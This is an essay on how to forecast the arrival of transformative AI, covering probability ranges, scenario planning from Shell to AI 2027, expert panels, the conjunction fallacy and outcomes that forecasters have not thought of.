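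The distinction is a good one, but these three ranges don't all have the same implications. A range of 0.5 to 0.7 implies that a pause is at least as likely to reduce the risk as not, while 0.45 to 0.65 leaves that undecided. The exact endpoints matter most when a decision depends on them, as does an exact probability. It would also be hard to settle the endpoints by scoring forecasts against outcomes, because statisticians have proved that no rule that gives a range a single-number score can have the properties by which good scoring rules for exact probabilities encourage honest forecasts.

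Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, argues that nearly everybody accepts some imprecision. If a friend put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847, most people would think it silly. The friend could defend the extra digits with the usual arguments for exact credences, such as that dropping them throws away information or exposes people to bad bets. Clifton thinks that anyone who finds these arguments unconvincing here has already accepted imprecision in principle and only needs to decide how much to allow.

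A commenter on the essay replied that 0.5 is just as exact as 0.50496847. The long number sounds silly because the extra digits don't affect any decision and suggest that the friend's estimate is extremely stable. This reply seems fair, since people give their height to the nearest centimetre without denying that they have an exact height. Clifton's example does challenge the view that evidence always supports exactly one number, but it justifies only a very narrow range, and a range as wide as Hanna's 24–66% needs a further argument about AI.

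### Forecasting AI without a median

DiGiovanni has made that argument in online debates with people who forecast AI timelines. He objects to exact central estimates, but he thinks forecasters' beliefs should still be probabilistic, and he dislikes being taken to mean that no outcome is more likely than any other. If a forecaster building a model found no reason to favour a median of 40 over one of 50, DiGiovanni would keep 40, 50 and everything in between. He would not keep both 2030 and 2060 as medians for artificial general intelligence, because AI progress seems to him too fast for 2060 to be reasonable.

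He holds that intuitions are only as reliable as whatever produced them. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but nobody has had such feedback on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and experts still disagree. He thinks the range should widen gradually as precedents get weaker, and he draws no line between events that have precedents and events that don't.

One critic answered that forecasters have done reasonably well at predicting less and less familiar kinds of event. DiGiovanni says this supports some precision in some fields, but nobody knows how much of it carries over to AI. The tournament data that Friedman and colleagues analysed seem compatible with both positions. Precision helped the superforecasters, but the benefit was detectable only down to steps of about nine percentage points. It would be surprising if people could do better than that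 on a question about 2035.

Another participant, who had worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, agreed that nobody could pin down its inputs precisely. He valued the model because it gave people a new way to think about timelines and made the forecasters' reasoning easier to follow. DiGiovanni liked the transparency too, but thought that if the forecasters' beliefs were that imprecise, publishing a range would be more transparent still. This needn't take much extra work, since modellers could run their model with every combination of inputs they find defensible and publish the earliest and latest medians.

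A forecaster with a range can also stay undecided after weak evidence that would sway someone at exactly 50%. Suppose a result comes in that is 1.2 times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035 as if it won't. Someone at exactly 50% moves to about 55% and now thinks arrival by then is more likely than not. Hanna's range moves from 24–66% to about 27–70%, so she is still undecided. It would take much stronger evidence to move her whole range to one side of 50%.

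The online essay *Imprecise Probability I* uses ranges to suggest why people give inconsistent timelines. When asked for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving, people may name the earliest year that any of their curves allows. When asked for the probability by a given year, they may name the lowest that any curve gives. Hanna would then answer "50% by the end of 2032" to the first question and "24% by the end of 2035" to the second, with the same set of curves in mind. The essay offers this only as a possible explanation, and the explanation would need some independent reason for people to pick the early end in one case and the late end in the other.

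*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) goes much further, arguing that nobody who cares impartially about everyone affected, including in the very distant future, is justified in preferring any action to another on the basis of its total consequences. The possible effects are so numerous and poorly understood that the range for almost any plan, including work to make AI safer, stretches from very good to very bad. Richard Ngo objects that people also have incomplete models of everyday decisions but aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that ignorance becomes paralysing only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about missing details, as he thinks it does for the far future but not for most ordinary problems.

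A person can accept ranges for timelines without going as far as he does. To compare two plans by their total consequences, Hanna would need to know which effects are good, how large they are and how they interact over centuries. She can say that transformative AI will more likely than not arrive by 2050 as long as every curve she can't rule out is above 50% on that date. All of hers are, although a critic who thought a median wait of thirty years was defensible would add one that isn't.

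## The case for scenarios

Scenario planners try to answer questions such as what the arrival of transformative AI would be like, who would control it and what would happen first. A planner can't get these answers from an exact probability or a range. Scenario planners look for the forces that drive events, decide which open questions matter most to their clients, and write a few contrasting stories that answer those questions differently. The clients then test each plan against every story. The stories usually come without probabilities, and many practitioners refuse to supply any.

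### Shell and the oil shock

The American strategist Herman Kahn popularised scenarios, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made them famous in business. Pierre Wack, who led much of Shell's work on them, argued in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually fairly accurate. They rest on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when companies need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

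Wack first tried scenarios at Shell's French subsidiary. Nobody knew how much natural gas would be available or whether France would open up its oil market, and combining two answers to each question gave four scenarios. They were consistent and covered a wide range, but they didn't help anyone make decisions. A later set for the whole company failed in the same way. Shell's managers were used to uncertainty, since they regularly bet millions on drilling, but the scenarios gave them no basis for judgment like the one geology gave them for drilling risks.

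The planners therefore started to separate what was uncertain from what Wack called predetermined elements. These are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, people downstream at Rishikesh can expect a flood within two days, and those at Benares several days later. The oil market had predetermined elements too. Demand for imports was climbing steeply, but no exporting country had both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the money. Saudi Arabia could pump far more than it needed to sell, and Iran would soon be running down its reserves. Both would do better by restricting output and raising prices.

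In 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios. In the first, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The second showed managers what would have to happen for business to go on as usual. One scenario in this second family needed three "miracles". Explorers would have to find enormous reserves in every oil region at once, although Shell's staff gave each region only a 30% chance. If the regions were independent, the chance of success in three of three would be 2.7%. Producing countries would have to sell their oil for money that inflation would then erode. And supplies would have to go uninterrupted by war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity.

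The managers were impressed, but no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack concluded that a scenario is useless unless it changes how managers picture the world. In his 1973 scenarios, prepared before the oil embargo began that October, he compared Shell to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. He also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early.

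This is the method's most famous success, though the account comes from the man who was in charge. It is also an odd argument for refusing to predict, because Shell's planners did predict. By 1973 they were certain that oil prices would rise sharply during the decade, and they had ruled out futures in which that didn't happen. They used scenarios for what they thought they could not forecast, which was the timing, the size of the rise and how governments would respond.

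### The climate dispute of 2001

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, borrowed Shell's approach to project greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, described scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". The report's 40 scenarios were built around four storylines, in which the world became either more global or more regional and put either economic growth or the environment first. Annual emissions in 2100 were 5.2 billion tonnes of carbon in one of the six main scenarios and 30 billion in another. The report called all six "equally sound" but said this did not mean they were equally likely.

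Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in 2001 that people can't assess a risk without some idea of its probability. As the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the argument, if experts didn't provide a probability, users would make up their own without the techniques experts have for controlling bias. Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), two of the people behind the scenarios, replied in *Nature* with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They thought social systems were fundamentally different from natural ones. Physicists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon will probably cause, but the amount of carbon depends on what people choose to do.

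Schneider was right about the users. Two climate scientists treated the scenarios as equally likely that same year, according to *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008). They arrived at a 90% interval for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. This shortcut is flawed because the answer depends on how many scenarios someone happened to write. Suppose Hanna writes four scenarios, and transformative AI arrives before 2036 in two of them. A reader who counts scenarios will conclude that the chance is 50%. If Hanna then splits one of the other two into versions with and without a war, that reader's estimate falls to 40%, although Hanna has learned nothing about AI.

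*Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, reviewed other arguments against probabilities. One is that nobody can say exactly where a world of "high globalisation" ends and another begins, so it's unclear what a probability would apply to. The reply is that rough comparisons such as "more likely" are still possible. Another argument is that publishing a probability might change the behaviour it describes, to which the reply is that a vivid story without a number can do the same. As for the objection about human choice, demographers routinely publish probabilities for population growth, which depends on billions of people's decisions about having children.

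A probability that depends on human choices is hard to use for the person making those choices. An engineer designing a sea wall has no influence over global emissions and can reasonably ask how likely high emissions are. A government deciding whether to cut emissions can't use the same figure. If experts think very high emissions are unlikely because governments will act, and a government takes this as a reason not to act, it undermines the forecast it relied on. The same problem would arise with AI. A school board can use Hanna's 46% to plan a curriculum, but a president considering a halt to AI development needs to know what would happen with and without one.

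The Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* found that the case for giving probabilities is strongest when a scenario consists mainly of one number, and weakest when it is a story with many qualitative elements. By that test, people who write AI scenarios have good reason not to give a probability for how China and the United States will treat each other after a breakthrough, but less reason to withhold one for the date. Giving a probability for the date is still not entirely easy, since the report also names technological innovation as something forecasters predict poorly.

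Van Vuuren and his colleagues proposed a compromise. They accepted that nobody could say how likely each storyline was, but within a storyline they gave probabilities to inputs such as economic growth, then ran a model of the energy system 750 times. The dispute continues. In 2020 Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert wrote *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* in reply to two researchers who considered the IPCC's highest emissions scenario very unlikely and wanted probabilities for all the scenarios. Lempert had argued earlier, with Nakicenovic and others in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), that people tend to mistake any published probability distribution for a fact about the world. They preferred to begin with the available policies and look for ones that would do acceptably in many futures.

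### AI 2027 and other stories about AI

*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario about AI. Unlike Shell's scenarios, it follows a single path until near the end. A fictional company automates its own research, and the story then splits into one version where the company races ahead and loses control of its AI and another where it slows down. A reader can use it to test how a plan would hold up if progress were very fast, but it includes no future with slow or stalled progress for comparison.

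The story was meant as an illustration, although its main events were the ones its writers thought most likely. Sarma and colleagues describe it both as a scenario exercise and as the most detailed public statement of the view that larger versions of current methods will be enough. Both descriptions are fair. Since the title also includes a year, it is unsurprising that newspapers reported the story as a prediction.

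In 2002 a small planning office in the Pentagon asked a consulting firm, the Global Business Network, to imagine the security consequences of an abrupt change in climate. The consultants described ocean currents shutting down, severe cooling in Europe and 400 million migrants by 2020. They said openly that this scenario was at the edge of what was plausible, and the office understood that. In early 2004 a London newspaper claimed to have obtained the study secretly and used it to attack American climate policy. Other papers took up the idea that somebody had suppressed it. *Global-Change Scenarios* suggests publishing extreme cases together with several moderate ones.

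The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows that advice more closely. It gives policymakers a set of futures. The fifth, "Take-Off", combines very rapid progress with dangerous AI systems, widespread job losses and a race in which safety comes second. The report also concludes that AI will become more capable by 2030 even in the scenarios where progress slows significantly, which Wack would have called a predetermined element.

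Sarma and colleagues urge planners to use forecasts to identify situations that are plausible, would matter a great deal and need more preparation. For AI, they sort expert opinion into a few positions and suggest testing a strategy against each.

| Position | Expected timing | What it suggests preparing |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of current methods are enough | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Urgent spending on safety, and plans for rapid social change |
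| Current methods need some new ideas | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Steady growth in government expertise |
| Current methods are close to their limits | 2050s or later | Rules for narrower AI, and research into other approaches |
| AI may advance quickly, but the economy will change slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Labour policy that responds to effects as they appear |

Scenarios separate futures that an average would combine. A government that averaged the first and third rows would prepare for the late 2030s or early 2040s, which neither group considers the most likely time. But the table doesn't show how a finance ministry should divide its budget between the rows. Calling a scenario "plausible" is also a judgment about its probability, even if nobody attaches a number to it.

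People also assume a timeline when a scenario leaves it out. In RAND's 2024 exercises, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much time they thought they had.

### Asking experts to vote on a scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction tournament, has tried to combine scenarios with probabilities. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute announced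 that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, and gave 28% to the slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

The experts had answered a different question, as a critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025). The survey asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress. The critic, who also commented on the launch post, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, says the institute agreed to make clear that the figures referred to the best match. By December, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was quoting a more accurate version, in which the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

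The rapid scenario only has to be the "best matching" of the three, which is much easier than coming true in full. Even if AI wrote only mediocre novels and cured no diseases, a panellist could still choose "rapid" if the other two descriptions seemed further from the truth. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of the probability that everything in the rapid scenario will happen.

A forecast of votes also differs from a probability. Suppose Hanna is sure that progress will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. A colleague thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, although Hanna thinks a majority for "rapid" is practically impossible and her colleague gives it a 23% chance. Both answers give the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". But readers who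 saw "a 23% chance of rapid progress" would probably take it to mean what the colleague believes.

The vote solves one of the climate researchers' problems. The panel will decide whether progress was moderate or rapid, so nobody has to define the exact boundary between the two, and the forecasters will learn how accurate their forecasts were.

The panel has since asked about dates more directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both dates are conditional on this happening before the end of the century, so an expert who gave that an 80% chance and answered 2050 would be giving only a 40% chance that it happens by 2050. In the same survey, the institute also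 asked when the rapid scenario would come about.

Scenarios seem most useful here as conditions for probability estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. A single overall figure would have hidden how much the experts think the risk depends on the speed of progress. Calculating that figure, however, requires weighting each estimate by the probability of its scenario, and the share of votes a scenario is expected to receive isn't that probability.

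### Why a good story seems too likely

Adding detail cannot make a story more probable, but it often makes people think it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In the summer of 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

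An invasion of Poland and a suspension of diplomatic relations can't be more likely together than the suspension alone, because every future with both events also includes a suspension. But a suspension is hard to imagine without a cause, and the invasion provides one, so the two together can seem more likely. Students made the same mistake when they judged a flood that would drown more than a thousand people somewhere in North America to be less likely than a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California.

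Scenario writers have good reason to add causes and details, since managers ignore stories they can't picture. But readers who find each step convincing may also find the whole story convincing, even when it probably won't happen. If a story about AI has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The probability of a whole story depends on how strongly each step follows from the ones before, as it did in Nate Silver's forecast for Donald Trump. If the first of five steps has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 65% chance. A story's improbability also isn't evidence against its ending. Suppose the five-step story has a 33% chance, and transformative AI would still arrive by the same date in half of the futures where the story goes wrong. The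 chance of arrival by that date is then about 66%. The unlikeliness of the details in *AI 2027* is therefore not in itself a reason to expect transformative AI later.

Writing several scenarios doesn't solve the problem, and it can also lead forecasters to give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked experts about the futures of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and Japan. After working through detailed scenarios for the different outcomes, they gave many of those outcomes higher probabilities, and the total rose well above 100%. For example, a forecaster might give an upheaval a 30% chance, then imagine three separate ways it could happen and give these 20%, 15% and 15%. Unless the forecaster also lowers the probability of no upheaval from 70% to 50%, the total is 120%. The open-minded experts, who were usually the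 better forecasters, were more prone to this mistake than those with one big theory, because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

A total of 120% shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. The original 30% may have been too low because it left out real dangers that the forecaster has since thought of. People can only notice the mistake if they write down probabilities and add them up. I think this is the best argument for giving scenarios at least some numbers, since someone who reads three frightening stories about AI without assigning them probabilities can easily come to believe all three.

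### What a scenario prepares people for

Practitioners reply that all of this concerns belief, and nobody has to believe a scenario to use it. A school can rehearse for a kitchen fire without expecting one. Shell's planners put the oil shock in 1975 and it came in 1973, but a manager who had thought through higher prices and slower growth was better prepared in either year. On this view, *AI 2027* should be judged by whether a government that had worked through it would respond better to a company automating its research, even if almost nothing else in the story came true.

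That standard is reasonable but demanding, and there is little evidence that scenarios usually meet it. At Shell itself, most of the decision centres that Wack considered critical were not really preparing until the embargo was close or had begun. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them. People also can't drill for every scenario. A civil service that spends a year preparing for a sudden takeoff has less time to prepare for mass unemployment or for an AI industry that runs out of money, and the choice among them depends at least roughly on how likely each is.

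How much a missing probability matters also depends on who is reading. Wack's planners met at length with the managers they wrote for, who could ask how seriously to take each story. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, numbers add little in that setting but become more valuable as the readers become more numerous and have less contact with the writers. *AI 2027* was published online for anyone to read. A companion forecast on the same website gives probabilities, but most people who have heard of the scenario know only the year in its title.

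## Whether the possible outcomes can be listed in advance

A forecaster who divides 100% probability among the possible outcomes needs to know what they are. Standard probability theory starts from a list of outcomes that exclude one another and together cover everything that could happen. If the forecaster leaves an outcome off the list, its share of the probability goes to the others.

Leonard Savage, who helped build the modern version of this theory, thought it was valid only in what he called small worlds. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he described a small world as one where people can always look before they leap, and a large world as one where they have to cross some bridges when they come to them. He thought it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small. A world in which AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did looks larger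 than most.

*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) emphasises that lacking an idea is different from lacking information. A surgeon in 1975 might not have known whether a patient would catch hepatitis from a blood transfusion, but could have estimated the chance, which was impossible for HIV because it was unknown until the early 1980s.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson call this problem limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*. They imagine a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the moth will eat it and a 10% chance that it won't. Her probabilities add up to 100%, so no bookmaker could offer her a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. But it hasn't occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. A moth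 that Australia released for this purpose in the 1920s did destroy the cactus, but some of the country's other attempts to control pests with imported species ended badly.

### "By 2035 or not"

Hanna replies that transformative AI either arrives by the end of 2035 or doesn't, so nothing that people have failed to imagine could be a third possibility. Her whole curve also covers every outcome, because any arrival date falls in some year and "never" covers the case where it doesn't arrive.

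This is an advantage of forecasting dates. A forecaster can list every year, but not every way AI might change family life or the conduct of war. However, the reply guarantees only that Hanna's two probabilities add up to 100%, as the conservationist's did. It doesn't show how to arrive at the 46%. People usually reach such a figure by thinking about how the event could happen and what could prevent it. The conservationist, for example, might add the chance that the moth eats the cactus in a drought to the chance that it does so without one. A forecaster who overlooks an important route to transformative AI, or an important obstacle to it, can list every possible outcome and still give them the wrong probabilities.

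The reply also depends on "transformative AI" meaning the same thing in 2035 as it does now. In Toby Ord's Forethought essay, hikers approaching a cloud find the idea of being "inside the cloud" less useful as they get close, when they can see only ten metres ahead, then nine, then eight. Ord thought in March 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was already "getting a bit misty". An article in *Nature* the month before had argued that the best existing AI should count as AGI. Ord would set a higher bar but agreed that the question was debatable. Someone who had predicted "AGI by 2030" could therefore have been right already or still have had years to wait, depending on whose definition was used.

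A vague boundary between outcomes can matter as much as weak evidence. Suppose Hanna thinks there is a 35% chance that by the end of 2035 everyone will agree that transformative AI has arrived, a 40% chance that everyone will agree that it hasn't, and a 25% chance that informed people will disagree. Her probability of arrival could be anything from 35% to 60%, depending on how she expects the disputed cases to be judged. If she expects 44% of them to be judged as arrivals, her probability is 46%.

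Forecasting websites try to remove the vagueness with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether an event has happened. In 2024, the Metaculus forecast for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 stood at 96%, based on more than 1,300 forecasters. The rules defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that if they took the forecast at face value, they would want governments everywhere to make a safe transition to AGI a priority. They agreed with the 96% under the exam-based definition, but thought that definition too watered down to guide policy, since exam results don't show whether AI will replace workers.

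Questions on forecasting websites need resolution criteria that a stranger can check, so they usually ask about something narrower than what people care about. Sarma and colleagues point out that narrower targets are easier to reach, which probably makes the dates on these websites earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions. An official who reads only a question's title may mistake an early date for a modest milestone as the date for a huge one.

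Even a demanding definition can refer to events years apart. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first time a capable system exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its widespread use and from measurable effects on society. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may spread much faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly. Still, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that could do every task was 69 years earlier than their median date for the full automation of labour, though the questions' wording may explain some of that gap.

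Forecasters could also predict a score instead of a threshold. Sarma and colleagues describe a proposal to adapt tests of human intelligence to AI and combine the results from ten areas, including reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. In Ord's story, this would be like asking how many metres ahead the hikers can see instead of whether they are in the cloud. Somebody would still have to decide what to measure, and a high score wouldn't show that society had changed.

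### Adding an outcome to the list

Suppose a colleague of Hanna's assigns probabilities to three possible outcomes for AI by the end of 2035: companies reach transformative AI by improving today's methods (30%), AI keeps getting better without becoming transformative (50%), or progress stalls because the methods or the money run out (20%). Then he realises that governments might also agree to halt AI development.

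A forecaster who discovers a possible outcome missing from his list has to add it, but Bayes' rule doesn't tell him how to adjust his probabilities. The rule only moves probability between outcomes already on the list, and it can never restore one that new information has ruled out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models how beliefs could change when the list grows. One of its examples is Columbus, who presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or end up at the bottom of the ocean, but couldn't have considered that he might find a new continent.

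On their account, adding a new outcome reduces the probability of every old outcome by the same proportion, so the old outcomes keep their relative likelihoods. If the colleague assigns a 10% probability to a halt, each of his other probabilities shrinks by a tenth.

| Outcome by the end of 2035 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods lead to transformative AI | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| AI keeps improving but isn't transformative | 0.50 | 0.45 |
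| Progress stalls | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Governments halt development | Not on the list | 0.10 |

If the new outcome gets a probability of δ, an old probability *p* becomes (1 − δ)*p*. This is called "reverse Bayesianism" because ordinary updating would undo the change. If the colleague later learned for certain that governments wouldn't halt AI, he would divide each remaining probability by 0.9 and get his original figures back.

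The example also shows why "by 2035 or not" offers limited protection against overlooked possibilities. Those two outcomes covered every case even before he thought of a halt, but thinking of it still lowered his probability of arrival from 30% to 27%.

The rule doesn't supply the 10%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of a new event, but argue that standard Bayesian theory has much the same limitation, because it doesn't tell people what probabilities to start with. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to write down a number. Chakravarty and colleagues found conditions under which the rule determines all the other new probabilities, but they assume that people learn how likely the new event is when they discover it. That may be reasonable for a drug trial in which one patient out of fifty has an unexpected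 side effect, but a forecaster who thinks of a worldwide halt to AI doesn't learn its probability by doing so.

Steele and Stefánsson object more fundamentally that the probabilities of the old outcomes often shouldn't shrink in proportion. Suppose a man's partner says she is working late, but he sees her going into his best friend's house. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This gives him an innocent explanation for what he saw, so an affair should become less likely relative to an ordinary friendship. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the relative probability of the two would stay the same.

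The colleague's discovery seems to have a similar effect. Governments are probably more likely to halt AI when it is about to transform the world than when progress has stalled. If so, most of the 10% should come from the probability he gave transformative AI. If all of it did, that probability would fall to 20% instead of 27%. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the proportional rule works only when the new possibility does not affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

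### Room for what nobody has thought of

The colleague could have put "something else" on his list from the start. Philosophers call such an entry a catch-all. Richard Ngo describes a report that sets aside 30% for everything the forecaster can't model, and that 30% is also a catch-all.

A catch-all outcome makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it also makes learning from evidence harder, a problem associated with the philosopher Abner Shimony. To update his probabilities, the colleague needs to know how likely the evidence would be under each outcome. He can't say how likely it would be under "something else", because he doesn't know what that includes.

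Suppose he reserves 10% for "something else" and gives his three original outcomes 27%, 45% and 18%. A year later, AI companies report that progress has sped up sharply. He thinks this news had a 60% chance of appearing if today's methods will lead to transformative AI by 2035, a 30% chance if AI will only keep improving, and a 10% chance if progress will stall. If the news was impossible under "something else", his probability for transformative AI through today's methods rises from 27% to 51%. If the news was certain under "something else", it rises only to 39%. His probability for "something else" could end up anywhere from 0% to 24%.

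He can still compare the outcomes he has named. Before the news, he thought transformative AI through today's methods was 0.6 times as likely as steady improvement without it. Now he thinks it is 1.2 times as likely, whatever the catch-all contains. He can therefore use evidence to judge which named outcome has become more likely relative to the others, even when he can't use it to judge how likely it is that none of them will happen.

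Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all covering everything else makes sense. To define it, people would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, so that they could subtract the ones they had thought of. The two philosophers prefer a "subjective catch-all", which stands for possibilities that people suspect they have missed. People use similar ideas in everyday planning. Someone choosing between cycling and driving to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies. People also go to film festivals hoping to discover kinds of film they have never heard of, and they can still judge whether going would be better than staying at home.

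A catch-all can also change a decision. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a plan to cool the planet by adding reflective particles to the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on the necessary scale, and even an organisation that studies how to govern it admits that most of the possible side effects are unknown. A policymaker might prefer the plan under every outcome she can describe but still reject it because she fears outcomes she can't describe.

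Forecasters must still decide how much probability to give the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people who expect to become aware of more possibilities should set their current probabilities at the average of those they expect to hold afterwards. This helps people who have some record to go on. If a forecaster finds that her old lists omitted the actual outcome about one time in ten, she has some reason to reserve 10% on the next one. The record is only useful if the next question resembles the earlier ones, which is hard to establish for transformative AI. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and showed how such people's choices could reveal how likely they think a discovery is, though this doesn't show whether their belief is reasonable.

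As with Ngo's 30%, the colleague's "something else" could include some outcomes in which transformative AI arrives by 2035 and some in which it doesn't. Before the news about faster progress, his overall probability of arrival by 2035 was therefore between 27% and 37%, which is imprecise but still informative.

DiGiovanni (2025) also uses missing outcomes to argue that people can't justifiably rank actions by their total consequences. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* proposes a version of expected value that explicitly includes what people are unaware of.

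*The Train to Arbitraryland* replies that it is unclear how poorly understood a problem must be before people can no longer trust their best guess. I think timelines are understood well enough to fall short of that point, wherever it is. An overlooked outcome with a 10% probability can by itself move the chance of arrival by at most ten percentage points. The same outcome could reverse the verdict on a plan, because there is no limit on how good or bad an unimagined outcome might be.

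### Assuming an outcome away

Forecasters can also leave out a known outcome by assuming it won't happen. Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in AI development when they forecast the dates they published in November 2026. This excludes an outcome they hope to bring about, since in the same post they call it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

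It is reasonable to forecast on the assumption that there will be no slowdown, since people deciding whether to support a pause need to know what will happen without one. But the result is a conditional forecast, not a forecast of what will happen. Suppose transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. A reader who took 60% as the overall probability would overestimate it by 15 percentage points.

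The overall probability depends heavily on politics. It would be 55% with a 10% chance of a slowdown, and 30% with a 60% chance. Two people could therefore agree on everything technical in the forecast and still differ by 25 percentage points on whether transformative AI will arrive, because they disagree about the chance of a slowdown.

"Assuming no slowdown" can also mean two things. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI would arrive by the date if nobody deliberately slowed it down. Governments would be more likely to act if they saw it coming, so suppose the chance of a slowdown is 50% if AI is on course to arrive and 10% if it isn't. The overall chance of a slowdown is then 30%. But AI arrives in only about 36% of the futures without a slowdown, because most slowdowns happen when AI was on course to arrive. A forecaster could honestly report either figure. 50% is more useful to a government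 deciding whether to intervene, while 36% is right for someone who learns only that no government intervened.

The condition in a conditional forecast can itself be vague. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that the risk from an asteroid is well defined if nobody tries to stop it, but the risk from AI has no such baseline, because AI exists only if people build it, and companies normally try to make their products controllable and reliable. It is also unclear what counts as a deliberate slowdown. If a company spends three extra months testing a model before release, people could reasonably disagree about whether that slowdown is "substantial".

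Other assumptions are easier to miss because they suppose that current trends will continue. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical progress will continue, even if at varying rates. They acknowledge this, and note that a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash, among other things, could halt progress, as has happened to AI before. A long stagnation is one of the easiest outcomes to think of, but they don't work out what it would be like. A planner who relied on their analysis alone would be poorly prepared for it.

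### Ranges and scenarios

A forecast that gives a range of probabilities still needs a list of possible outcomes. Each of the curves behind Hanna's "24% to 66%" spreads 100% over the same possibilities, so the range leaves no probability for an outcome missing from that list. But ranges are a natural way to express doubt about how much probability a catch-all category should get. Karni and Vierø mention a model by the economist Kochov in which people who know that their picture of the world may be incomplete hold a set of probability distributions instead of one.

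The colleague could use a range for the outcomes missing from his original list. If he gives them a combined probability of 0% to 20% and shrinks the others in proportion, his 30% for transformative AI through today's methods becomes 24% to 30%. The missing outcomes might include other routes to transformative AI, so his overall probability of arrival becomes 24% to 44%. He still has to justify the 20% limit. Without a limit, the range for arrival would be 0% to 100%.

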